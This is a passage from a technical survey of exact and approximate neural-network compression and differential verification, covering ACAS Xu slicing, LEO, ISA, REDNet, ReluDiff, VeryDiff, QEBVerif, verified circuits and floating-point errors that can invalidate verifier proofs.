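| also relaxed, error up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
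| also relaxed, error up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The last step removes another 0.3 per cent of the neurons and makes the limit about 200 times as large. Lahav and Katz say that the limits are far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller. But the method proves nothing tighter, so for the last row it guarantees the same advisory only where the two lowest scores differ by more than 1,050.

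### Cutting the input region into pieces

Over the full input region, only about one in 24 ACAS Xu neurons could be removed without any loss of precision. On a smaller region, fewer neurons switch between active and inactive, so more can be removed.

Lahav and Katz use this in a method called slicing. They cut the input region into pieces, make a copy of the network for each piece, and simplify each copy separately. To process an input, the system finds the piece that contains it and runs the matching copy.

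They divided the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into eight equal parts, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 pieces. Bounds from mixed-integer programs showed that 67.3 per cent of the neurons were phase-redundant in an average piece. Lahav and Katz then ran the complete procedure on 50 randomly chosen pieces:

| Outcome | Average share of neurons |
|---|---|
| removed, phase-redundant | 70.2% |
| removed, result-preserving | 12.3% |
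| not settled within the time limit | 7.2% |
| kept as necessary | 10.3% |

In total, 82.5 per cent of the neurons were removed, compared with about 4 per cent for the uncut region. Only the removals in the first row leave the outputs unchanged, while those in the second preserve the choice of advisory but not the scores. The final check on a whole set of result-preserving neurons succeeded in 75 per cent of the pieces. In some pieces every neuron could be removed, which reduced the network to a single linear function, while in another only 58 per cent could be removed.

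The mixed-integer bounds found 68.5 of the 70.2 percentage points of phase-redundant neurons, and the verifier, with up to four hours per query, added the other 1.7. Anyone who only wants exact removals could reasonably stop after computing the bounds. The bounds take less computation than the verifier, but they still require solving almost 20 million optimisation problems, two for each of 300 neurons in each of 32,768 pieces.

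The larger drawback is storage. An original ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. Even if every piece had collapsed into a linear function, which takes 30 numbers, the pieces together would need about 980,000, or 74 times as many as the original. In practice, with 17.5 per cent of the neurons left, spread evenly over the layers, each copy needs about 530 numbers even if merging adds no connections. At four bytes per number, slicing all 45 networks in this way would take about 3 gigabytes. The networks were meant to replace tables of several gigabytes, so slicing them loses most of the memory they saved. It makes sense only where memory is plentiful and the answer has to come quickly.

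Like other methods that split the input ranges, slicing is practical only for networks with few inputs. For images, Lahav and Katz suggest splitting the value ranges of a small hidden layer instead and keeping a single copy of the layers before it, but they leave this for future work.

### Exact compression and how the network was trained

The number of redundant neurons also depends on training. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) present LEO, which removes phase-redundant neurons (they call them "stable") from image classifiers. Like Lahav and Katz, they use mixed-integer programs to find these neurons.

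LEO merges always-active neurons without adding connections between distant layers. It looks for a neuron whose incoming weights are a combination of those of other always-active neurons in the same layer. Suppose three such neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ + 2
h₂ = x₂ + 2
h₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 5

for inputs between −1 and 1. Then h₃ = h₁ + h₂ + 1, so the next layer can use the first two neurons and a larger constant instead of the third. The constant is 5 − 2 − 2. The published pseudocode adds the biases of the remaining neurons instead of subtracting them, which would give 9, but the proof in the same paper has the correct sign. If every neuron left in a layer is always active, LEO removes the whole layer.

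Serra and colleagues tested LEO on handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers. They trained some of the networks with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. Each cell gives the average accuracy and the share of hidden neurons removed for 31 networks.

| Neurons per layer | No penalty | Small penalty | Five times the small penalty |
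|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96.7%, none removed | 97.2%, 8% removed | 95.8%, 22% removed |
| 50 | 97.6%, none removed | 97.8%, 15% removed | 96.1%, 29% removed |
| 100 | 98.0%, none removed | 98.1%, 15% removed | 97.1%, 31% removed |

LEO could not remove any neurons without the penalty, but a small penalty made the networks compressible and slightly more accurate. The penalty shrinks a neuron's weights until its bias is far larger, so the bias alone determines whether the neuron is active. All of the compression came from removing neurons that were always inactive. Many others were always active, but LEO could not merge them because their weights were not combinations of one another.

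LEO solves separate optimisation problems for each neuron, which took about seven minutes for two layers of 100 neurons. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with a single problem. Its algorithm, ISA, uses the fact that two inputs are enough to show that a neuron switches between active and inactive. It first runs the training set through the network and records which states each neuron takes. A mixed-integer program then looks for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state they haven't yet taken. Each such input shows that more neurons are not stable. When the solver proves that no such input exists, every neuron seen in only one state is stable.

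ISA was typically 83 times as fast as LEO's approach on digit classifiers and 183 times as fast on CIFAR-10 classifiers. On sufficiently large digit classifiers, it allowed the removal of about 20 per cent of the neurons and 40 per cent of the connections, with the same accuracy as networks trained without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, it allowed the removal of up to 56 per cent of the connections. But the networks were small, with at most five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, and most runs on the largest ones exceeded the three-hour limit.

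Serra and colleagues also checked whether ordinary pruning would have found the same connections. When pruning removed the same number of connections, smallest weights first, it kept 18 per cent of those that ISA had proved useless. Some of these had such large weights that pruning would have removed them only after nearly all the others. This is the same problem as in the v₄ example, but in networks trained for a real task.

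For larger networks, they tried skipping the proof and using the training set to decide which neurons to remove. Between 32 and 42 per cent of neurons, depending on the data set, never activated on the training images. About 1 per cent of these did activate on the test images, so removing them would have been a mistake.

### When merging makes a network larger

Counting neurons can give a misleading picture of a network's size. Removing an always-inactive neuron always saves weights, but merging an always-active one by substitution connects every neuron in the previous layer directly to every neuron in the next. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, work out when this pays. If n neurons in a layer are linear, and the neighbouring layers have p and q neurons, merging removes n(p + 1 + q) parameters and adds p·q. The new connections can be shared by all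 the merged neurons, so merging reduces the size of the network only if

n(p + 1 + q) > p·q

Most hidden layers in an ACAS Xu network sit between two layers of 50 neurons. Merging the linear neurons in such a layer adds 2,500 parameters and eliminates 101 for each neuron removed, so at least 25 of the layer's 50 neurons must be linear before merging reduces the parameter count. In the last hidden layer, which feeds only five outputs, five linear neurons are enough. Lahav and Katz found, on average, fewer than one always-active neuron per network on the uncut region.

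Dobler and Lemmerich looked for provably linear neurons in 61 classifiers by checking whether a neuron's inputs, weights and bias were all non-negative, in which case it can never switch off. No neurons passed. This test is much weaker than computing bounds, so the result is only weak evidence of how many neurons were always active. They then merged neurons that were active on most of a sample of inputs. Most of the classifiers kept their accuracy at a quarter of their original size, but some lost a great deal of it. They use "lossless" to mean unchanged accuracy on test data, not identical outputs.

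There is a way to merge always-active neurons without direct connections between distant layers. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and three always-active neurons. The two outputs depend on these neurons only through the sums

m₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1
m₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7

so two new neurons can replace the three. The second sum is at least 3, and a ReLU passes it on unchanged. The first can fall to −1, so Zhong and colleagues add 1 to it before the ReLU and subtract 1 afterwards. In general, this construction needs one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer. Their tool, REDNet, therefore starts at the output, where layers are narrow, and works backwards, so that each layer feeds one that has already shrunk.

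*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) contains a variant that doesn't need to know the bounds, as long as the incoming values are never negative. It replaces any number of always-active neurons that feed K outputs with K + 1 neurons. For incoming values g₁ and g₂, the outputs 2g₁ − 3g₂ and g₂ − g₁ become

max(0, 3g₁) − max(0, g₁ + 3g₂)
max(0, 4g₂) − max(0, g₁ + 3g₂)

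Both use the same subtracted neuron, so two outputs need three neurons. The result is exact in real arithmetic, but in single precision the scores in that study changed by about 0.00003 because the rearranged sums round differently.

REDNet achieved far larger reductions than any of the methods for the full input region. Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had on average about a tenth as many neurons. The largest network went from 286,820 neurons to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. But each reduced network matches the original only in a small box around one image, so it is useful for one verification query and unsuitable for classifying other images. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on the reduced networks and 2.5 times as fast on the largest one, but only 1.12 times as fast on a network that kept two thirds of its neurons.

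*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) also shrinks networks for a single query, but it merges neurons whose values are merely similar, such as those for neighbouring pixels. A proof about the reduced network also holds for the original, although the two networks don't compute the same outputs.

### Removing neurons that matter a little

Exact removal leaves many neurons that switch only on a tiny part of the region. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) remove these neurons anyway in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. They wanted smaller networks to use inside larger optimisation problems, where each ReLU that can switch adds a yes-or-no decision for the solver.

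The method first uses bounds to find neurons that are provably inactive, and deletes them. It then takes neurons that are active on at most 10 per cent of sampled inputs and lowers their biases until they are inactive on the whole sample. Before deleting these neurons, it adjusts the biases in the next layer to cancel the average error. The method also merges pairs of neurons with nearly proportional values, and finally raises the biases of neurons that are almost always active. In a demonstration on a small random network, these steps reduced the number of linear regions from 107 to 44 while keeping the outputs very close to the original.

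The main test was a model of aviation fuel production that contained three networks. With the reduced networks, the solver needed 40 to 50 per cent less time and found solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. The error between the samples has no proven limit, but one could be added, because changing a bias changes the ReLU's value by at most the same amount. Lahav and Katz's calculation could then carry this error through to the outputs, though their ACAS Xu results suggest that the limit would often be too loose to be useful.

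Running a verifier after each removal avoids these loose limits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. They set neurons or image filters to zero one at a time. If the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay within a tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region, they leave that component out. Each check compares the network after all removals so far with the original, so small errors can't build up unnoticed.

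Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using sampled inputs instead of proofs. All the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The table shows how many of the sampled circuits did, along with the average number of components kept.

| Task | Kept, sampling | Kept, proof | Sampled circuits within tolerance | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
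| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

Sampling took less than a second in every case, but more than half of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were at most about a quarter larger, but took much longer to compute.

Removing components one at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with yes-or-no values combined by exclusive or, an operation in which two equal values cancel. A circuit that combines x₂ with two copies of x₁ computes x₂, because the copies cancel. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the correct answer. A search that tests only single removals would therefore keep all three components. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, so Hadad and colleagues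 also compute a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

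## Proving that a smaller network stays close to the original

Exact removal produces its proof along the way, because every step starts from the original network. Most small networks are made in other ways, such as pruning a network and retraining it, storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation), or training a small network to imitate a large one (distillation). These methods don't produce a proof that the new network behaves like the original, so someone has to compare the two.

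### Three kinds of agreement

Equivalence on an input region can mean identical outputs, outputs that differ by less than a tolerance ε, or the same label. Two networks can agree within ε and still assign different labels, or assign the same label when their outputs differ by more than ε.

Doubling every output weight of the toy network, for example, turns the outputs for (3, 4) from (−2, 2) into (−4, 4). The order of the outputs never changes, so every input keeps its label, but for large inputs the outputs can differ from the original by any amount. Adding 0.1 to y₁ instead keeps the outputs within 0.1 of the original everywhere. But for the input (2.01, 4) they change from (−0.02, 0.02) to (0.08, 0.02), and the label changes from 2 to 1. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, also found cases among trained networks where the two tests gave different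 answers.

Requiring each output of the smaller network to stay within a tolerance ε of the original's suits networks whose outputs are quantities, such as a steering angle. In a classifier, it also preserves the label wherever the original's highest score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2ε.

Someone who cares about only a few properties can verify them again on the smaller network instead of comparing the two networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to save time by reusing the small sets of constraints that ruled out each case in the original proof. These carried over well to quantised networks, where most neurons keep their states, and less well to pruned ones. The overall speed was still disappointing, partly because the tool relied on a conventional LP solver.

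### Both networks in one query

The basic method combines the two networks into one. Both receive the same input x, their layers run side by side, and an extra layer subtracts one set of outputs from the other. The result is an ordinary ReLU network, so any verifier can check it. For a tolerance check, Q describes a difference of at least ε in either direction. For a label check, each query takes an ordered pair of different labels, k and j, and searches for an input that the original network labels k but for which the smaller network scores j above k. This requires 20 queries for five outputs and 90 for ten.

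A complete verifier will eventually reach a result, but it may take far too long. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested the easiest case, a network combined with an identical copy of itself, where the true difference between the outputs is always zero. ReluVal, a leading verifier at the time, ran for several hours without proving that the difference stayed within a small tolerance, and DeepPoly, which is incomplete, could not prove this either.

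### Why subtracting bounds fails

An example adapted from theirs shows the problem with bounding the two networks separately. The original network contains the neuron h = max(0, 2.1x), which rounding changes to h′ = max(0, 2x), where x runs from −1 to 1. Separate bounds put h between 0 and 2.1 and h′ between 0 and 2, so subtracting them puts h′ − h between −2.1 and 2. The lower limit would require h to be 2.1 while h′ is 0, which can't happen because both neurons receive the same x. The true difference is −0.1x for positive x and zero otherwise, so it stays between −0.1 and 0.

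Differential verification bounds the difference directly. The sums entering the two neurons differ by −0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h′ − h lies between −0.1 and 0.1 as well. In the next layer, the difference has two causes. The incoming values differ, and so do the weights:

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

If w is 3.1 and rounding makes it 3, the first term lies between −0.3 and 0.3 and the second between −0.21 and 0.

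| Method | Bounds on the difference after the second weight |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | −6.51 to 6 |
| Differential verification | −0.51 to 0.3 |
| True range | −0.51 to 0 |

The gap widens with depth. In a network with two hidden layers of two neurons, Paulsen and colleagues rounded every weight to the nearest whole number. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds gave a range of −25.76 to 22.93 for the difference between the outputs. Running ReluVal on the combined network did little better, giving −21.36 to 19.13. Their own tool, ReluDiff, gave −0.53 to 6.81 on its first pass.

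### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff goes through both networks layer by layer and bounds each neuron in the original, its counterpart, and the difference between them. Each of the two neurons may be always active, always inactive or able to switch, giving nine combinations, and ReluDiff has a rule for each. If the final bounds are too wide, it cuts the range of one input in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

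ReluDiff also uses the difference between the two networks to choose which input's range to split. In one of the examples, the networks respond almost identically to x₁ but quite differently to x₂, so ReluDiff splits the range of x₂. A tool that analyzes only the original network would split the range of x₁, because that network's output is most sensitive to x₁.

Paulsen and colleagues reduced the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits and posed 842 problems, with a time limit of 30 minutes each. The tolerance was 0.05 for the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for the digit networks, whose scores typically run from −10 to 10. They ran ReluVal and DeepPoly on the combined networks.

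| Region | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, regions of known properties | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel within 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, any change to 3 pixels | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Smartphone activity data, every input within 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

For one ACAS Xu region, ReluDiff checked 42 networks in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal needed more than six hours. ReluVal had to check over 66 million pieces of the region, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff. But on the largest digit classifier, which had 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 problems when every pixel was free to vary.

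These proofs cover only one output, the score of the expected label. Another label's score could rise above it without violating the tolerance, so the proofs don't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. The same group's next tool, NeuroDiff, uses finer approximations but still checks only that output.

### VeryDiff

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which checks all the outputs. It describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, a form called a zonotope. In the example above, x is one of these unknowns, and both neurons depend on it. But each ReLU that can switch adds another unknown for its own approximation error. Because the two errors have separate unknowns, they don't cancel when one zonotope is subtracted from the other, and the range for h′ − h is still −1.1 to 1.05. VeryDiff therefore tracks the difference in a third zonotope,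 which narrows the range to −0.1 to 0.1. In a similar example with two identical networks, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) bounds the difference between −1 and 1 without the third zonotope and at exactly zero with it.

Both networks need the same number of layers, but the layers may differ in width because VeryDiff can put zeros in the gaps left by pruning. Differential tools now support pruning, and VeryDiff's main tests used pruned networks. *SimCert* (2026) nevertheless gives a lack of such support as one reason for proposing probabilistic certificates for compressed networks.

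The smaller ACAS Xu networks had 5 to 30 per cent fewer neurons than the originals, and the regions came from known properties. The smaller digit networks had 5 per cent fewer neurons, and the regions surrounded 100 images. In these regions, either every pixel could change by 3 to 6 grey levels, or 15 to 24 pixels could take any value. The tolerances were again 0.05 and 1, with two minutes per query.

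| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN on the combined network | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou on the combined network | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv, an older equivalence tool | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff answered 303 of the 306 ACAS Xu queries, and in half of them the pruned network was not within the tolerance. Pruning by the size of the weights evidently changes these networks a good deal, so the check is worth running. On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools answered, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. The setup put α,β-CROWN at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it had a single processor thread and no graphics card. It still found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on digits, so it makes sense to attack the smaller network first and try to prove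 equivalence only if the attack fails.

Teuber and colleagues also compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff on NeuroDiff's single-output property. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu cases to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit cases to 410.

Without the third zonotope, the number of proofs on ACAS Xu fell only from 150 to 149, because with five inputs VeryDiff can cut the region into pieces small enough for ordinary bounds to work. On digits, the number fell from 352 to 23.

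Tracking differences works best when the two networks have similar weights, as they do after rounding or light pruning. A distilled network usually has weights unrelated to the original's, and often fewer layers. The term (w′ − w)h is then as large as the values themselves, so tracking differences has little advantage over the combined query.

A verifier can also split on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, instead of on single neurons. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, run one network on two nearby inputs and split into cases by which input gives a neuron the higher sum. The difference after a ReLU always lies between zero and the difference before it, and within each case two straight lines describe that range exactly. Of 817 problems, their tool solved more than tools that split on single neurons.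 They didn't compare different networks, but the same bounds on the difference after a ReLU hold there too.

### Comparing labels

VeryDiff's third zonotope doesn't help with same-label equivalence. On the pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with it and 895 without it, because computing it takes time. Teuber and colleagues explain that same-label equivalence has to hold even where two labels are tied in the original network. Suppose that label 1 leads by g in the original and by g′ in the smaller network, and that g′ is known to be at least g − 0.2. Where g is zero, g′ could be as low as −0.2, so the label could change. If g were at least 2, g′ would be at least 1.8 and the label would stay the same.

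They therefore require the same label only where the original is confident. Many classifiers turn their outputs into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^yᵢ by the sum of e^yⱼ over all labels. A confidence of at least δ implies that the label leads every other by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

The largest output before the softmax exceeds every other by at least 2.2 when the network's confidence is 90 per cent, and by at least 4.6 when it is 99 per cent. So if none of these outputs moves by more than 1.09, every input with at least 90 per cent confidence keeps its label.

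The formula is exact for two labels, but with more labels it also includes some inputs on which the network is less confident. With five labels, the top label can lead each of the other four by 2.2 and still have a confidence of only 69 per cent. VeryDiff then has to prove agreement on those inputs too, so it may fail even though the networks agree wherever confidence is above 90 per cent.

This definition can cover much larger regions. Teuber and colleagues used it on small networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Small networks are valuable there because the detector has to process its data in real time. The regions were boxes that extended 0.1 to 3 standard deviations from the average input, rather than small neighbourhoods around individual examples. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The accuracy of some pruned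 networks had fallen from about 75 per cent to below 40, so many of the other cases probably did not satisfy the definition.

A result of this kind means little without its confidence threshold. For three of the networks, both tools proved agreement only at a confidence of 99.99999 per cent. Such a high threshold may exclude most inputs, and if it excludes all of them, the property holds trivially.

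### Rounding errors in quantised networks

Rounding weights to 16 bits changes them very little. Small devices often use 8 bits or fewer, and they round the values passed between neurons as well as the weights. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the total error that both kinds of rounding cause in the score of the predicted label.

In one example, each weight has four bits, two for the fraction, so it must be a multiple of 0.25. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.25 and 0.75. Over a region of nine whole-number inputs, the largest error is 0.067. Rounding only the weights would give a largest error of 0.044, so an analysis that ignores the rounding of values would miss about a third of the error.

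QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. A quantised neuron can also hit an upper limit, so there are 18 combinations of states instead of nine. In the example, this bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118. These bounds prove a tolerance of 0.25 but not 0.1, although the error does stay within 0.1. When the bounds are too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks in a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete.

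The table shows how many of 25 tasks the layer-by-layer analysis proved without the mixed-integer program. The tasks used one ACAS Xu network, five inputs with a radius of 3 steps around each, and tolerances from 0.05 to 0.4.

| Bits per weight | Separate bounds, subtracted | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 |

With 8 or 10 bits, the two networks are close, and tracking the difference between them gives tighter bounds than subtracting separate bounds. With 4 bits, the rounding errors are so large that subtracting separate bounds works better. Both methods give valid bounds, so a user can compute both and keep the tighter one. The size of the input region matters just as much. At a radius of 26 steps, QEBVerif's analysis proved only 5 of 25 tasks even with 10 bits.

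The same idea applies to networks rewritten for other reasons. Some services run a network on encrypted data, so the operator never sees the input. The usual encryption scheme can add and multiply but can't compute a ReLU, so developers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a fixed range. They normally estimate this range from samples. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to ordinary images could push a value out of range and ruin the output. In one CIFAR-10 network, this was possible for about 47 per cent of images. They extended differential verification to compute ranges that the values can't leave for any permitted input, and to prove a limit on how much the new network can differ from the original.

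### Proving that a repair is local

A repaired network is also a second version of an original, and the same check can prove where the repair changed nothing. The one-dimensional network with the fault near x = 6.1 computes y = 1 − 20h₁ + 40h₂ − 20h₃. Halving the three weights to −10, 20 and −10 raises the lowest output from −1 to 0, which repairs the property y ≥ 0. The change in the output is

10h₁ − 20h₂ + 10h₃

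From 0 to 6, all three neurons are inactive, so the change is zero. From 6.2 to 10, all three are active, and the change is 10(x − 6) − 20(x − 6.1) + 10(x − 6.2), which is also zero. Two queries therefore prove that the repaired network is exactly equivalent to the original outside the interval from 6 to 6.2. Bounding the three terms separately would only show that the change from 6.2 to 10 lies between −76 and 76, so the tool has to keep the formulas in terms of x, as ReluDiff does while no neuron can switch between active and inactive.

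Raising the constant from 1 to 2 would also repair the property, but it would change the output by 1 everywhere, so the equivalence check would immediately return a counterexample.

With more inputs, the area outside the repaired box can be cut into at most two boxes per input, each checked with one query. That means at most ten queries for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a digit image. Differential verification suits this task because the difference between the two networks is exactly zero up to the first layer that the repair changed.

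Repairs that change existing weights usually shift the outputs slightly everywhere, so requiring the outputs to agree within a tolerance, or the labels to match, is more realistic than requiring exact agreement. The requirement should also exclude inputs that the original got wrong, because a good repair should generalise to them. The combined query contains both networks, so the verifier can limit its search to inputs on which the original satisfies the property and the repaired network chooses another label. Boetius and colleagues made the same exception for ACAS Xu, but they compared the networks on samples and so could only estimate the agreement.

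An exact equivalence query can test whether one of Fu and Li's patches fades out steeply enough to leave distant linear regions unchanged. Fu and Li prove that patching a new region doesn't break regions patched earlier, so a user can keep adding patches as new faults appear.

### Merging neurons and allowing for the error

Some methods build a smaller network with a known error from the start, often only to make verification easier.

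*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that take nearly the same values on a data set. It keeps one and adds the other's outgoing weight to that neuron's. If h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal, for example, 2h₁ + 3h₂ becomes 5h₁, with an error of 3(h₂ − h₁). Similarity on the data set doesn't limit this error on other inputs, but if a verifier proves that h₁ and h₂ never differ by more than 0.1, the sum is never wrong by more than 0.3.

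*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* uses proven bounds to find neurons whose values must lie close to some constant, and replaces them all with that constant. Suppose three neurons always lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and feed the next neuron through weights 2, −1 and 3. Together they contribute 4, with an error of at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. The smaller network therefore adds the range from 3.4 to 4.6 to the next neuron's sum, and the verifier has to prove the property for every value in that range. The proof carries over to the original network because the three neurons' actual contribution always lies in that range.

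Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, start with a small network and enlarge it only when necessary. Their small network over-approximates the original. For a property that sets an upper limit on an output, this means the small network's output is never below the original's.

Merging neurons with their largest incoming weights can achieve this. Take two values g₁ and g₂ between 0 and 1 and the output

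y = max(0, 2g₁ − g₂) + max(0, g₁ − 2g₂)

The larger weight on g₁ is 2 and the larger weight on g₂ is −1, so the merged output is 2 · max(0, 2g₁ − g₂), which is never below y. Its maximum is 4. If the property is y ≤ 4.5, the verifier can prove it using the merged neuron. If the property is y ≤ 3.5, the verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), where the merged output is 4. The original network outputs only 3 there, so this is a false alarm, and the merged neuron is split before verifying again. If a counterexample also violates the property in the original network, the search ends.

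Elboher and colleagues added this procedure to the Marabou verifier and report that it significantly improved performance. The procedure helps when the verifier can get an answer from one of the first few small networks. If the verifier has to undo every merge, it does extra work and still has to check the full network.

A simpler option is to prune the network first, then verify and deploy the pruned version. The proof applies directly to the deployed network, so no comparison is needed, but it doesn't cover the original.

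### Circuits that provably match the full network

A circuit is also a smaller network that should agree with a larger one. Hadad and colleagues check their circuits with the plain method, joining each candidate to the full network so that both receive the same input. Their proofs cover small boxes around the images in a batch, and the boxes are about the size used in the verification competition. Each batch has its own circuit, and other images may need other components, even if they belong to the same class.

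Setting the removed components to zero may give some of them a value they never take in normal operation. Other researchers use average values instead. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to stay within the tolerance on each image in the batch for every combination of values that an input in the region could produce in the removed components. The query therefore has two inputs, one for the circuit and one that supplies the values of the removed components. The table shows how many of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, and how many components each kind of circuit kept. All the circuits found with proofs passed.

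| Task | Passed, zeros | Passed, averages | Kept, zeros | Kept, proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 65.6 | 90 min |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 34.3 | 48 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3 min |

The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, so the guarantee took more computing time but hardly any extra components.

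Requiring both this guarantee and the earlier one, agreement on every input in the region, also helps the search. Under some conditions on the two regions, adding components to a valid circuit then never makes it invalid. So if no single component can be removed, no group can be either, and a one-at-a-time search avoids the exclusive-or trap.

The same fact gives a lower limit on the size of a circuit. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the agreement, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Suppose that the groups {a, b}, {b, c} and {d} all have this effect. A valid circuit then needs at least two components, because it must contain d and a member of each of the other two groups. Hadad and colleagues searched for such groups with up to three members and used a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of each.

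*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead certifies that its method would find the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the data set used in the search. This guarantee makes the circuit more trustworthy as an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the circuit and the full network agree on any region of inputs.

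## Checking the verifier's own answer

When a verifier reports that no violation exists, a repair loop ends or a simplification tool deletes a neuron. This answer is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that a "no violation" answer usually comes without evidence, so the user has to trust the verifier.

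A false counterexample does little harm, because running the network exposes it. A false "no violation" answer can end a repair too early. In simplification, it leads to the deletion of a neuron that mattered, and later steps start from a damaged network. NNSimplify relied on 535 "no violation" answers for the ACAS Xu networks.

A verifier can be wrong because of a bug in its code or rounding in its calculations. Even a correct proof usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds after almost every step.

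### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly, but standard rounding turns 16,777,217 into 16,777,216.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all equal to 1, with weights 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1, but in single precision the result depends on the order of addition:

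(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Using real arithmetic, a verifier correctly proves that this neuron outputs 1, but the network may output 0 when it runs. In double precision, the neuron outputs 1 in both orders.

Software libraries add numbers in whatever order is fastest. The order can depend on the processor, the library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run.

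### Networks that pass verification and still fail

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether ordinary rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof. They trained two image classifiers and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened test images until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the label, then searched the permitted changes for one that did alter it when the network ran. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found an input that contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least accurate of the five ways accounted for 32 of the 82.

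*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that these failures concern darkened images, not the original test images. It also reports failures on unaltered test images, within the distance that had been proved safe.

An incomplete verifier's loose bounds give it some accidental protection against false proofs. Jia and Rinard found that one such tool, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. They still obtained a false proof from CROWN with a network they had designed themselves. Verifiers often merge always-active neurons into the next layer, while the running network computes the layers separately. The two calculations agree in real arithmetic but round differently, and Jia and Rinard exploited this difference. Simplification tools perform the same merge, so their "exact"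 removals are exact only in real arithmetic.

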